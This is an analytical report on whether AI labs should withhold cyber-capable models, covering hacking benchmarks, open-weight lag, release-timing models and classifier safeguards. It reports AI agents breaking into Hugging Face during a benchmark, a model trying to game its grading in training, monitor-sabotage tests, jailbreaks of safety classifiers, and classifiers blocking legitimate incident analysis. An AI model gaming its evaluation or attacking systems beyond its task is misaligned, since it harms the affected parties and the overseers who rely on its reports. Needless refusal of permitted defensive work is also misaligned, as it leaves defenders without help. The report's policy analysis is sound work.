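Several tests had also become too easy to show which of the top models was better. A faulty test can reach that point well below a score of 100 percent. The main dispute is over CyberGym, which asks models to crash programs using 1,507 known flaws. Mythos Preview scored 83.1 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8. The essay's author treated this near-tie as the best evidence against a large jump, believing that the test still left room for higher scores. Epoch AI suspects that it left almost none, partly because about 5 percent of the tasks describe the flaw too vaguely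 to solve. The gap between the models was wider on ExploitBench, a newer and harder test.

The tests also measure different skills. Capture-the-flag exercises test broad knowledge of hacking techniques, whereas ExploitBench requires one long, delicate piece of work against a real browser engine. In a single CAISI report, GPT-5.5 led by about 5 points on CTF-Archive, but the typical chance error in that gap is about 4 points, so the lead may be due to chance. Mythos Preview led by 16.5 points on ExploitBench, ten times the typical error. These results are compatible because the models were about equal at short exercises and Mythos Preview was much better at building exploits.

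Results were similar on a third benchmark, ExploitGym, which OpenAI's agents were working on when they attacked Hugging Face. Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 of the benchmark's 898 real flaws and GPT-5.5 for 120, according to Mosk.

Ten attempts at a network attack are too few to tell similar models apart. If two models each had a 25 percent chance of finishing, their totals out of ten would differ about four times in five. GPT-5.5 went from 2 successes to 3 between AISI's April and May reports. The difference between 6 and 3 is slightly stronger evidence, and the Cooling Tower result is stronger still, because only one model completed it.

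Most testers give every model the same number of tokens, but *How good is Mythos?* puts GPT-5.5's price per token at a fourth or a fifth of Mythos Preview's. An attacker on a fixed budget could therefore run GPT-5.5 several times as often. This helps most when many independent tries improve the odds of success, such as when looking for flaws across thousands of files, and less when every try fails at the same difficult step.

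Epoch AI's estimate for exploits, seven months, seems the better one because it includes the April version and harder tests, but its range is wide, from 3 to 13 months. For finding flaws, nobody had a good test that was still difficult enough. Earlier models were already good at finding them, and Epoch AI thought Mythos Preview was better mostly because it raised fewer false alarms and judged more accurately which flaws were serious. A model can therefore be months ahead of its rivals at writing exploits but barely ahead at finding flaws.

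### How far open-weight models are behind

OpenAI limited the least restricted versions of GPT-5.5 to vetted defenders, so attackers could not freely use its full abilities. The argument that withholding a model is futile depends more on when someone will publish the weights of an equally capable one, because no company can then vet the users, monitor them or withdraw the model.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that leading open-weight models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 hacking tasks, then measured the time between an open model's release and that of the earlier closed model that had done about as well. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, a lag of four months. On simulated network attacks, it matched only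 Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a lag of almost seven months.

In similar tests of models from January to September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months. The institute warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The institute also did not tune its setup for the open models, so it probably underestimates them slightly.

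A lag in months is easier to interpret alongside the rate at which models improve. In February, AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks the best models could complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that pace, a model 4 to 7 months behind can complete tasks about a third to a half as long as those the best models can. If the best models improve faster, an open model can be fewer months behind and still have the same gap in task length.

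Kimi K3 narrowed the gap in July but did not close it. It did not run its own code on the target in any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the strongest models succeeded in 20 on average, a difference too large to be due to chance. In the network attack, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. Its score was close to the average of 16 that Opus 4.6 reached in AISI's first evaluation. By this measure, Kimi K3 was about five months behind, well within AISI's range.

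Kimi K3's one complete success in ten attempts means that an attacker with access to a small, badly defended network could now have a downloadable model try to take it over unaided. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that such attacks are no longer confined to a few closed models, and call the remaining gap "real but narrowing". They add that Kimi K3's overall rating rests on ExploitBench alone, and that the institutes tested the American models with some safeguards switched off. Ordinary customers would get less help from those models, so a criminal who pays for one would have a smaller advantage over a criminal who downloads Kimi K3 than the scores suggest.

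The Chinese models' own safeguards did little. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused to build an exploit on ten ExploitBench tasks. Kimi K3 did not refuse either. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally declined a task, the British testers asked again.

Open models are also cheaper to run. A full attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. V4-Pro was weaker, so most of those attempts would stall at the same steps, but criminals who try thousands of poorly protected targets need only a few successes.

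### The tools and people around the model

Riegler and colleagues think that comparisons between models leave out much of the danger. A model usually works within software, often called a harness, that experts design to split up the work, give the model tools and check its results. The same model can be harmless in one harness and dangerous in another, so restricting the model controls only part of what an attacker needs.

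To illustrate this, the researchers wrote a program of about 550 lines with nine planted flaws and searched it with a tiny model of 1.2 billion parameters. In the full experiment, the model was combined with a tool that looks for suspicious patterns in code, a handmade collection of inputs likely to cause crashes, and a checker that detects memory errors. This system found all nine flaws in about four minutes on an ordinary laptop. When the researchers removed the handmade parts, the model, working largely on its own, identified the right line for two of the flaws, named the type of one correctly, and never crashed the program.

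The comparison shows that a model can get credit on a test for work its tools did, but it is much weaker evidence that good tools can replace a good model. The researchers had tested and revised five versions of their system on the same nine flaws, so it was bound to do well on them. Conventional tools found seven of the nine, and the one finding the researchers credited to the model duplicated another component's. Real programs have hundreds of thousands of lines, and nobody knows in advance where the flaws are or how many there are. The researchers concede most of this and describe the experiment as a case study.

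They also never tried a larger model. The obvious next experiment would be to run small, medium and large models in the same harness, then without it. If a model like Mythos Preview found most of the flaws without the harness, that would be a strong argument for restricting it, because its owner would no longer need the expertise that went into building the harness. Anthropic engineers without security training got working exploits overnight, which suggests that it would.

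Riegler and colleagues cite better evidence from AgentFlow, a system other researchers built to improve harnesses automatically. With the model held fixed, scores on 89 tasks ranged from about 20 to 80 percent depending on the harness. AgentFlow then used an open-weight model to search a widely used web browser and found ten zero-days, all of which the browser's maker confirmed. Two were critical flaws that let an attacker escape the browser's protective sandbox. The search took a week on a cluster of 192 specialised chips, which a state or a well-funded gang could obtain but most criminals could not.

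This seriously weakens the hope that withholding one model will keep zero-days out of attackers' hands. Mythos Preview still matters, though, because an attacker who obtained it could put it into the same harness. Better tools make every model more dangerous, and a strong model probably keeps its advantage over a weak one until the task becomes easy for both.

Opponents of Riegler and colleagues reply that most attackers lack the expertise to build a good harness, so restricting the best models still protects against them. Riegler and colleagues answer that states and organised criminals, the groups policymakers worry about most, have that expertise, and that once someone publishes a harness, other attackers no longer need the expertise to build one. Both points seem right, and together they imply that restrictions work better against amateurs than against professionals. Riegler and colleagues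 accept that restrictions buy time and remain necessary, but they think governments expect too much from them.

### Anthropic's forecasts

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it estimated that another company would release a model with similar hacking abilities in 6 to 18 months, Axios reported. On 2 June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse.

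GPT-5.5 completed the simulated network attack within a month, so by that standard the April estimate overstated how long OpenAI would need. The estimate looks better if the standard is building exploits, because GPT-5.5 fell short there. The clearest candidate for a match with Mythos Preview is GPT-6 Cyber, which arrived seven months later and produced exploits for the Linux kernel on a scale that nobody has reported for GPT-5.5. Google had also released Gemini 4 Argon by then.

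The June forecast covers the period from 2 December 2026 to 2 June 2027, so it is too early to call it wrong. "Many" other companies is a demanding standard, however, and only two others, OpenAI and Google, have so far judged a model of their own dangerous enough to need a special programme for vetted defenders. Some companies were still far behind. On CyScenarioBench, a test of complete attacks by the security company Irregular, Mythos Preview succeeded in 29.2 percent of runs and Mythos 5 in 36.7 percent, while Epoch AI lists a score of zero for Meta's Muse Spark. It also lists zero for Gemini 3 Pro, an older Google model, but Google has made considerable progress since then.

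Anthropic's worry about missing safeguards has already come true for weaker models, since GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 would both help build exploits. Kimi K3 was still well short of the leading models when the two institutes updated their joint assessment on 12 August. No public test since then appears to have shown an open-weight model matching Mythos Preview.

An open-weight model might match Mythos Preview roughly between March and June 2027, in the second half of Anthropic's window. Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend among leading models, so a typical leading model would reach its level in about November 2026. The estimate assumes that open-weight models follow 4 to 7 months later. With Epoch AI's full margin of error, the range runs from November 2026 to December 2027. The estimates of the lead and the lag also come from different sets of tests, so the dates are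 too uncertain to plan around a particular month. Defenders who want to be reasonably safe should use the early end of the range.

### Who was actually delayed

Anthropic's decision did not delay rival developers, who were already working on similar models. If anything, the announcement told them what to test for.

Amateurs and ordinary criminals were delayed for longer than the headlines in May suggested. In April, someone without an approved account could not get exploits of Mythos Preview's quality from a downloadable model, and they still could not in August, so the delay for building exploits was at least four months. The delay for finding flaws was much shorter, perhaps close to nothing, because public models were already good at it. An attacker who could write exploits without help therefore gained little from Mythos Preview that they could not get from a cheaper model with some patience.

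States and the best-equipped gangs are mostly in this last group. They employ people who write exploits, can afford a week on a large cluster, and have more ways to steal or borrow access. Their delay was probably the shortest, but nobody outside those organisations can measure it.

Honest users also had to wait, and people who make the futility argument are right to count this as a drawback. A freelance security researcher could not apply for a Mythos model until October, six months after the announcement. An adequate substitute was available sooner, because from the spring OpenAI gave verified individuals access to GPT-5.5 with fewer blocks. It was nearly as good for checking reports and finding flaws. But like criminals, volunteers who needed a difficult exploit to convince a sceptical maintainer had to do without one.

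The delay for criminals also depended on other AI companies. OpenAI had a model of nearly the same strength within weeks and could have sold its full abilities to anyone. It chose to vet users instead, and so did Google in the autumn. If either company had published the weights of a model as capable as Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restrictions would have stopped protecting anyone.

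## When a delay is worth its cost

Withholding Mythos Preview delayed criminals and honest users alike. Whether the delay was worthwhile depends on how much harm the criminals would have done with the model and how much the honest users would have prevented. Commey set out this trade-off mathematically.

Commey distinguishes three groups that withholding a model may delay. They differ in how easily they can find a substitute. Skilled attackers, such as state agencies and organised gangs, can steal a model, distill it, buy access through a middleman or use a rival's release. Ordinary defenders, such as volunteer maintainers and small organisations, have fewer of these options. Casual attackers have almost none and use whatever is easy to get.

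### Who gains from a release

In Commey's model, skilled attackers find a substitute at a rate of s per year and defenders at a rate of d. Skilled attackers therefore wait 1/s years on average, and the chance that one still has no substitute after t years is e^(−st). The baseline sets s at 0.95 and d at 0.70, which gives average waits of about 13 months for skilled attackers and 17 for defenders. Commey chose both numbers to illustrate the argument, not from data.

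If the developer releases the model, everyone has it immediately. People who would have had a substitute by then anyway gain nothing from the release, while everyone else gets the full gain. The table shows each group's average gain as a share of the full gain, assuming the model is equally useful to everyone.

| Time after the decision | Skilled attackers | Ordinary defenders | Casual attackers |
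|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 79% | 84% | nearly 100% |
| 1 year | 39% | 50% | nearly 100% |
| 2 years | 15% | 25% | nearly 100% |

The best argument against withholding a model for long is that, after a year, release would help the average defender more than the average skilled attacker, because more defenders would still be waiting without it. In Commey's baseline, the model is slightly more useful to attackers than to defenders, which narrows the gap after one year to 0.43 for attackers and 0.47 for defenders.

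When attackers have several independent ways to get a substitute, s is the sum of the rates for each. Suppose that theft contributes 0.20 to the 0.95, distillation 0.15 and rivals' releases 0.60. If the developer made theft impossible, s would fall to 0.75 and the average wait would rise from 13 months to 16. Good security at one company therefore adds little time if rivals' releases are the main source of substitutes.

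### Why the percentages do not settle the matter

The percentages don't measure how much harm each group would prevent or cause with the model. Suppose that over the period in question, full access would let defenders prevent 100 units of harm, skilled attackers cause 60 and casual attackers cause 20. After a year, release would let defenders prevent 50 units, while skilled attackers would cause an additional 23 and casual attackers an additional 20, for a net reduction of 7 units. If casual attackers could cause 30 units instead, release would increase harm by a net 3 units, even with the same rates s and d.

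Publishing the weights also has a permanent downside, because nobody can recall them. A downside of 8 units would be enough to reverse the first result.

Defenders could also be the group that gets a substitute faster. With s at 0.2 and d at 1.5, release after one year would add 82 percent of the full gain for skilled attackers and only 22 percent for defenders. Something like this may have happened with some defenders in 2026, since those OpenAI verified in the spring soon had a fairly good substitute for Mythos Preview.

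### When broad release beats control

Commey also works out how quickly skilled attackers must find substitutes for release to be the better choice. Let H be the harm these attackers would do if they had the model from the first day. Let N be the net benefit of release's other effects: better defence and other legitimate uses, minus casual misuse and the permanent harm of losing control of the weights.

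Withholding prevents only the part of H that skilled attackers would have done before finding a substitute. With ρ as the discount rate, which gives less weight to later harm, that part is H × ρ/(s + ρ). Release is better when N is larger than this, which happens when s exceeds

s\* = ρ × (H/N − 1).

Commey writes the same threshold as ρθ/(1 − θ), where θ = 1 − N/H. He uses ρ = 0.35, so harm a year from now counts about 70 percent as much as harm today. If H is 100, the thresholds are as follows.

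| Net benefit of everything else (N) | Threshold s\* | Release is better if skilled attackers' average wait is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or less | none | never better |
| 10 | 3.15 | under 4 months |
| 20 | 1.40 | under 9 months |
| 30 | 0.82 | under 15 months |
| 50 | 0.35 | under 34 months |
| 100 or more | none | always better |

At the baseline wait of 13 months, the developer should release the model if N is 30 and withhold it if N is 20. Nobody can currently estimate N that precisely, so the formula is more useful for identifying what people disagree about than for making the decision. Someone who expects casual attackers to do enormous damage will estimate that N is below zero, in which case it doesn't matter how fast states catch up.

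N is larger if independent defenders protect things that a few big partners would miss. A thousand maintainers may each know a different program, and a second team at Microsoft would not replace them. Commey shows that, under fairly weak conditions, the threshold falls as independent defenders' work becomes more productive.

If a hostile state already has an equally good model, withholding the lab's model does nothing to reduce that state's abilities and may deprive the people it attacks of a useful defensive tool. Withholding the model is still worthwhile if doing so prevents enough casual misuse and permanent harm to outweigh the loss to those defenders.

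### The chance of being protected in time

If chosen defenders get a head start with the model, Commey's formula gives the probability that one of them is protected before attackers find a substitute and before the public release.

Let m be the rate at which chosen defenders finish, so that they take 1/m years on average, and let t be the length of the window in years. The chance that a defender finishes in a brief moment du, after u years, is me^(−mu)du. The chance that attackers still have no substitute at that point is e^(−su). Multiplying the two and adding up every moment from 0 to t gives

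m/(m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m + s)t)).

This formula restates Commey's Proposition 5 in simpler notation. The first factor is the chance that the defender finishes first, and the second is the chance that either side finishes within the window.

The table shows a defender's chances when s is 0.95. Its two shortest windows are 13 days, how long Google restricted Gemini 4 Argon, and 63 days, the time between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Mythos 5.

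| m | Average time to protection | 13 days | 63 days | 1 year | No public release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 years | 2% | 8% | 26% | 34% |
| 2 | 6 months | 7% | 27% | 64% | 68% |
| 2.5 (Commey's baseline) | 5 months | 8% | 33% | 70% | 72% |
| 5.8 | 63 days | 18% | 59% | 86% | 86% |

Several of Glasswing's partners had the model for weeks before the announcement, so their real window was longer than 63 days, but a defender who needs six months would probably still not have finished. In a short window, doubling the speed of the work helps about as much as doubling the window. With m at 2, doubling the speed raises the 63-day figure from 27 to 46 percent, and doubling the window raises it to 43 percent. With a one-year window, doubling the speed adds 16 percentage points, while doubling the window adds only about 3.

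The hardest input to estimate is m, because a system is protected only after someone has found the flaw, checked it, written a patch and installed it. In May Anthropic reported that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to patch. That would put m at about 26, but the average presumably covers only flaws that had been patched, and most had not.

By November, maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to 680 open-source projects. If those reports had been waiting three months on average, m would be about 0.5, without counting the time users take to install the patches. The true figure could be higher, because Anthropic misses some fixes, or lower, because VulnCheck found only 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. A large company probably repairs its own code much faster, so a single value of m for all defenders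 would be misleading.

### How long the window should be

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz et al., 2026) models the same decision as a game that a lab, a defender and an attacker play in weekly rounds. The lab first chooses how long to keep its new model from the attacker. The defender must then find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and users take another nine weeks to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or work backwards from the patch once it is out.

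Each step has a weekly chance of success, which is higher with a better model. For a single flaw, their figures imply these average times, ignoring attacks that start from the patch.

| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker has an exploit | Defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| nobody (both use Claude Opus 4.6) | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| everybody | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| only the defender | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

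Giving the better model to both sides widens the attacker's lead from a week and a half to three weeks, because defenders have more steps to complete. The defender finishes first only in the last row. This supports sharing a withheld model with defenders, since a company that shares it with no one leaves them in the first row.

Early access for defenders was the best policy in 80 to 95 percent of the simulations, depending on which new model the lab was releasing. For Mythos Preview, the best window was 24 weeks when the two sides were working on two flaws at once, and 12 weeks for a single flaw. Landolt and colleagues caution that these are not precise durations. Five simulated experts, all running on GPT-5.1, estimated the weekly chances from benchmark results. The researchers also had no data on what a delay costs the lab, so they tried a range of costs and calculated the 24-week window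 using one for which a window of moderate length was best.

The game also has no rival labs, so the attacker stays a generation behind until the window closes. With Commey's s of 0.95, skilled attackers would have about a 35 percent chance of finding a substitute within 168 days. Landolt and colleagues therefore make a good case for giving defenders access first, but a weaker one for keeping everyone else out for almost half a year.

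### What the parameter scans found

Commey compared four policies in a fuller version of his model, in which a large lead for attackers does disproportionate harm. He scored each policy at his baseline, with higher scores being better. He then varied thirteen inputs over 2,048 combinations and counted how often each policy scored best.

| Policy | Baseline score | Best in this share of combinations |
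|---|---|---|
| controlled access only | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| chosen defenders first, then open weights with safeguards | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| open weights with safeguards at once | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| open weights with minimal restrictions at once | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The percentages depend on which values Commey considered plausible, so they are not probabilities that a policy is right. Controlled access came out best in only 7.7 percent of combinations when he narrowed the ranges, but in 32.3 percent when he widened them, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4 percent.

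In these scans, the amount of casual misuse affected the results more than the speed of skilled attackers did. Controlled access won in 2.5 percent of combinations when casual misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2 percent when it was in the highest. Its share fell from 25.3 percent when skilled attackers were in the slowest quarter of their range to 12.9 percent when they were in the fastest. People who argue about withholding tend to talk about skilled attackers, such as China and criminal gangs, rather than casual misuse.

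The scans also provide little guidance on how long a window should last. In the baseline case the best length was 1.72 years, but Commey had capped the length at two years and warns against treating the result as a recommendation. In some other cases the best window was either a few days or nearly two years, and neither was noticeably better than immediate release with safeguards.

### Where the assumptions fail

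If attackers get substitutes for the withheld model at a constant rate, those still without one are as likely to get it in the thirtieth week as in the first. In reality, substitutes arrive when a rival finishes training, and the wait changes over time. AISI found that open-weight models' lag in hacking ability had shrunk to 4 to 7 months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a slightly longer lag for the newer GLM-5.3.

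If attackers were certain to get a substitute after exactly six months, a six-month window with m at 2 would protect 63 percent of chosen defenders. Extending the window to a year would protect no more of them in time. Under Commey's constant rate, the same extension appears to raise the figure from 52 to 64 percent. A developer who knows roughly when rivals will catch up should therefore plan around that date.

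**Independence.** Commey treats each group's search for a substitute as separate, but one release can supply every group at once. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) reports that Moonshot's open-weight model matched Anthropic's on three new simulated networks. Moonshot had published the weights in November, about five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, a lag in line with earlier ones. Casual attackers, whose rate Commey treats as close to zero, could download the model on the same day as everyone else.

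The window itself can also raise s, because each chosen defender is another place from which the model can leak.

Commey's model assumes that a group either has an adequate substitute or has none. But GPT-5.5 was a good substitute for Mythos Preview at finding flaws and a poor one at building exploits, so each ability needs its own value of s. A group may also have a model's weights without being able to use them. For the earlier Kimi K3, Moonshot recommends a system with at least 64 specialised chips, which a national laboratory may have but a small hospital does not.

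Every alternative to permanent control that Commey considers ends with the weights being public. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google mostly choose instead between vetting each user and selling a hosted model with safeguards to everyone. They can withdraw a hosted model or tighten its classifiers, so releasing one risks much less permanent harm. Skilled attackers also have to find a jailbreak for a hosted model, whereas they can remove the safeguards from open weights. For both reasons, applying Commey's results to a hosted model probably overstates the risk of making it generally available.

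But safeguards on a hosted model can also hinder defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face staff wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruders. The commercial models they tried refused because the records contained real attack commands, so the staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, running on their own machines. Commey assumes as a baseline that safeguards deter 62 percent of casual misuse and reduce defenders' effectiveness by 13 percent, but a team responding to an attack could lose much more effectiveness than that.

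### What a company would have to measure

Commey lists six quantities that a real decision needs and that nobody has measured:

- how long skilled attackers take to get an adequate substitute by any route
- how long different kinds of defenders take to get one legally, and what it costs them
- how long defenders take to turn access into working protection
- how many attackers only a public release would enable, and how much harm they would do
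- how much extra protection a wider group of defenders produces, and whether a given ability is cheaper to use for attack or for defence
- how often safeguards block legitimate defensive work, how long an exemption takes, and whether defenders can keep sensitive records on their own systems

The fourth may be the most important, given how strongly casual misuse affected the scans, but it is also the hardest to measure before a release. There is some evidence from Fable 5, which anyone could buy from June. Anthropic could count the accounts it closed for attempted hacking and estimate how many of their owners could have done the same damage without the model.

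A company that earns money from restricted access has a financial interest in these estimates. Commey points out that a company can also gain by releasing too much, for example by giving a model away to undercut a competitor while other people are harmed by its misuse. Outsiders should therefore see the estimates behind a decision as well as the decision.

The third quantity would be the easiest to publish. Each Glasswing partner knows when it got Mythos Preview, when it confirmed each flaw and when it shipped the fix. Even anonymous totals would replace the guess for m with a measured value for large companies, and regular internet scans could measure how many machines had installed the patches.

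## How companies reopen a decision not to release

A company could have three reasons to release a model it has withheld. Its safeguards may have improved enough to prevent serious misuse. Defenders may have used their head start to fix flaws that attackers could have exploited. Or rivals may have caught up, so that withholding the model no longer keeps the ability from anyone. Anthropic and Google each opened up a restricted model in 2026, and both relied on improved safeguards. Each gave the public a version that blocks the hacking abilities it had worried about most, and kept the version without those blocks for vetted users.

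### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

When Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing on 2 June 2026, it said it was working as fast as it could to make abilities like those of Mythos Preview generally available. This required very robust safeguards against misuse in hacking, which Anthropic said neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built yet. It gave no release date. On 9 June, 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview, it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone.

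Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly Anthropic had gone from lacking sufficient safeguards to selling a public version. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at the company, said in Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) that the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails".

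In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on those guardrails, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). On 2 June, it had written that safeguards needed to be strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough not to get in defenders' way. Fable 5's safeguards were strong but not precise. In the model's system card, Anthropic acknowledged that it had put coverage first in order to launch sooner and would work on precision afterwards. This worked well for users such as accountants, who never need an exploit, but poorly for security researchers. The 2 June statement also gave no indication that a release was a week away, and Anthropic would be easier to believe on such matters if it had said so.

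Before Fable 5 launched, the British AI Security Institute, outside hackers in a bug bounty programme and Anthropic's own staff all tried to break the safeguards against its use for hacking. Anthropic concluded that breaking them was extremely difficult but not impossible. The US government was less confident, and a reported jailbreak led it to impose controls that took the model offline from 12 June until 1 July.

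### How the split works

Anthropic trains its models to decline some dangerous requests, but Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so any difference between them has to come from the systems around the model. The most important of these are the safety classifiers. Fable 5's new classifiers react to four subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts at distillation, and work on building frontier AI models.

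When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5 in one of Anthropic's apps, the latest Claude Opus model (Opus 4.8 at launch) answers instead, and the user sees a notice naming that model. Programs that call Fable 5 directly get a refusal with a reason, unless their developer has arranged for a weaker model to take over. On hacking tests, Fable 5 therefore does about as well as Opus 4.8, and where the classifiers don't react, it does about as well as Mythos 5. Unless attackers find a jailbreak, they gain little from Fable 5 that they couldn't already get from Opus.

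Classifiers sometimes miss dangerous requests, so Anthropic also blocks a range of requests that it knows are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

| Setting | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Small margin | 90 of 100 | 200 of 9,900 |
| Large margin | 99 of 100 | 1,500 of 9,900 |

The larger margin blocks nine more harmful requests and 1,300 more harmless ones, or about 144 harmless requests for each harmful one. That may be worthwhile if the nine would have produced working exploits against hospitals, but not if an older model would have answered them anyway.

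The margin also protects against weak jailbreaks, because a user who gets only slightly past the classifiers usually reaches requests that were probably harmless. More serious jailbreaks unlock either one specific dangerous behaviour (a narrow harmful jailbreak) or a whole class of them (a universal jailbreak). On 30 June Anthropic said that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

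Handing requests to a weaker model works only while that model is too weak to be dangerous itself. On its page for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5, the Opus model it sold in November, scored 67.6 percent on CyScenarioBench with its safeguards off. Mythos 5.1, which was available only to vetted users, scored 61.7 percent. The fallback model therefore outscored a recent restricted model on this test, and it is safe for general sale only because it has its own classifiers.

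### Wrongly blocked requests, up to version 5.2

Blocked requests became a major complaint among developers over the summer, and the classifier Anthropic repaired in June made blocks more frequent. Joseph Perla, whose company routes customers' requests to different AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly for this reason. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported on 1 September that improved safeguards would intervene 85 percent less often on medical and biological questions, and that some users would see roughly 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

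Those are large reductions, but without the starting rate we can't tell how often the classifiers still interrupt people. If they had interrupted 20 sessions in 100, an 85 percent cut would leave 3, while at one in 100 most people would never have noticed them even before the cut. A company can also reduce interventions either by making the classifier better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones or by shrinking the margin and letting more of both through. To tell which one happened, outsiders would need to know how many harmful requests the new version misses.

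Anthropic kept the split when it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes one underlying model, with Fable open to all users and Mythos to vetted organisations. The safeguards reduce performance very little in general scientific work. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 percent, and Anthropic attributes such gaps to tasks where the safeguards intervene. The loss must be far greater in the fields the classifiers target, and Anthropic lists only Mythos 5.2's scores for hacking and protein design.

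### Thirteen days at Google

Google described its restriction on Gemini 4 Argon as temporary from the start. Kavukcuoglu announced on 30 September that the model was "rolling out soon", but Google had confirmed no date for the general launch, according to Kanchwala's *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*. Google explained that releasing such abilities safely "requires a phased approach", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*.

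*Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026) gives the fullest account of what remained to be done. Google was strengthening its safeguards against misuse for hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Internal and external red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses, had already tested these safeguards, and Google was still adjusting them in response to feedback from the first users. It was also taking part in the US government's voluntary process for giving officials access before release. Google also had monitors that followed Argon's reasoning and actions and could stop it.

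When Google opened Argon to the public on 13 October, subscribers to two of its paid plans got it in the Gemini app and in Search (Oberoi, *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here*, 2026). Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), published the same day, reports that Argon did not sabotage the systems that monitor it in tests designed to tempt it, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. These results concern the model's own conduct and don't show whether a criminal could persuade it to write an exploit.

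Much of the testing therefore came before the final 13 days. Two weeks with real users is probably long enough to find blocks that annoy many users and jailbreaks that are easy to stumble upon, but short for finding more difficult jailbreaks. According to Zorz's report, Google's announcement didn't set a standard the safeguards had to meet, so outsiders can't tell whether Argon passed a demanding test or Google found no reason to wait longer.

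The version without safeguards against hacking stayed with vetted defenders and Google's own teams. Google had ended up with the same arrangement as Anthropic.

### Restricted models that never become public

OpenAI used this arrangement before either of them. In April, Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reported that the company planned to release one version of its model widely with strong safeguards and give a more permissive version to vetted defenders. Ordinary customers did not have to wait for the general version, so OpenAI had no decision about that version to reverse.

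OpenAI trained separate cyber models to refuse less, whereas Anthropic puts different safeguards around one set of weights. Anthropic's method is easier to adjust, because retraining a small classifier takes much less compute than retraining a large model. OpenAI's method offers more protection if the outer filter fails, because the general model also refuses requests itself. When OpenAI removed that filter for Daybreak Blue customers, the model still refused nearly all of the most advanced requests. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights, so if all of Fable 5's classifiers failed at once, the user would be talking to Mythos 5.

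Companies usually replace their restricted models instead of releasing them. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to a few organisations in April and followed it with restricted versions based on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6. Google did the same with its smaller models. In July it reserved Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber for governments and trusted partners without publishing selection criteria or a general release date, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026). Six weeks later it introduced Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, also restricted. Mythos Preview does not appear to have gone on general sale either, since Fable 5 came from a newer model.

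The question of when to reverse a decision not to release a model is somewhat artificial, because by the time a company is ready to release the model, it has a better one and can apply what it has learned about safeguards to that one. The old restriction lapses because nobody wants the old model any more.

### Which ground actually held

| Ground | Fable 5, 9 June | Gemini 4 Argon, 13 October |
|---|---|---|
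| Safeguards had improved | yes, but they blocked many harmless requests | probably, though Google set no public standard |
| Defenders had used their head start | only partly | no |
| Rivals had caught up | nearly at finding flaws, less so at building exploits | yes |

Defenders had not finished, and neither company said they had. In late May, maintainers had not yet patched most of the serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. A defender who needs six months on average to turn access into protection would probably not have finished in 63 days, let alone 13. If unfinished repairs were a reason to wait in April, they were still a reason in June. Anthropic could release Fable 5 anyway because its classifiers, if they worked, kept the public from using the model to search for the remaining flaws.

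The case for Google's release depends more on what its rivals had already released. Fable 5 had been on sale for most of the summer. On CWE-bench, which tests how well models repair vulnerabilities, Argon only tied for first place. A month earlier, SC Media's *Google launches Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber* had reported that Google's small restricted model beat Mythos 5 at finding flaws on CyberGym, with a score of 86.2 percent. That is weak evidence, because the best models had little room left to improve on that test by then. But a criminal who wanted a strong general model in October had several to choose from, so withholding Argon would have done little to limit that person.

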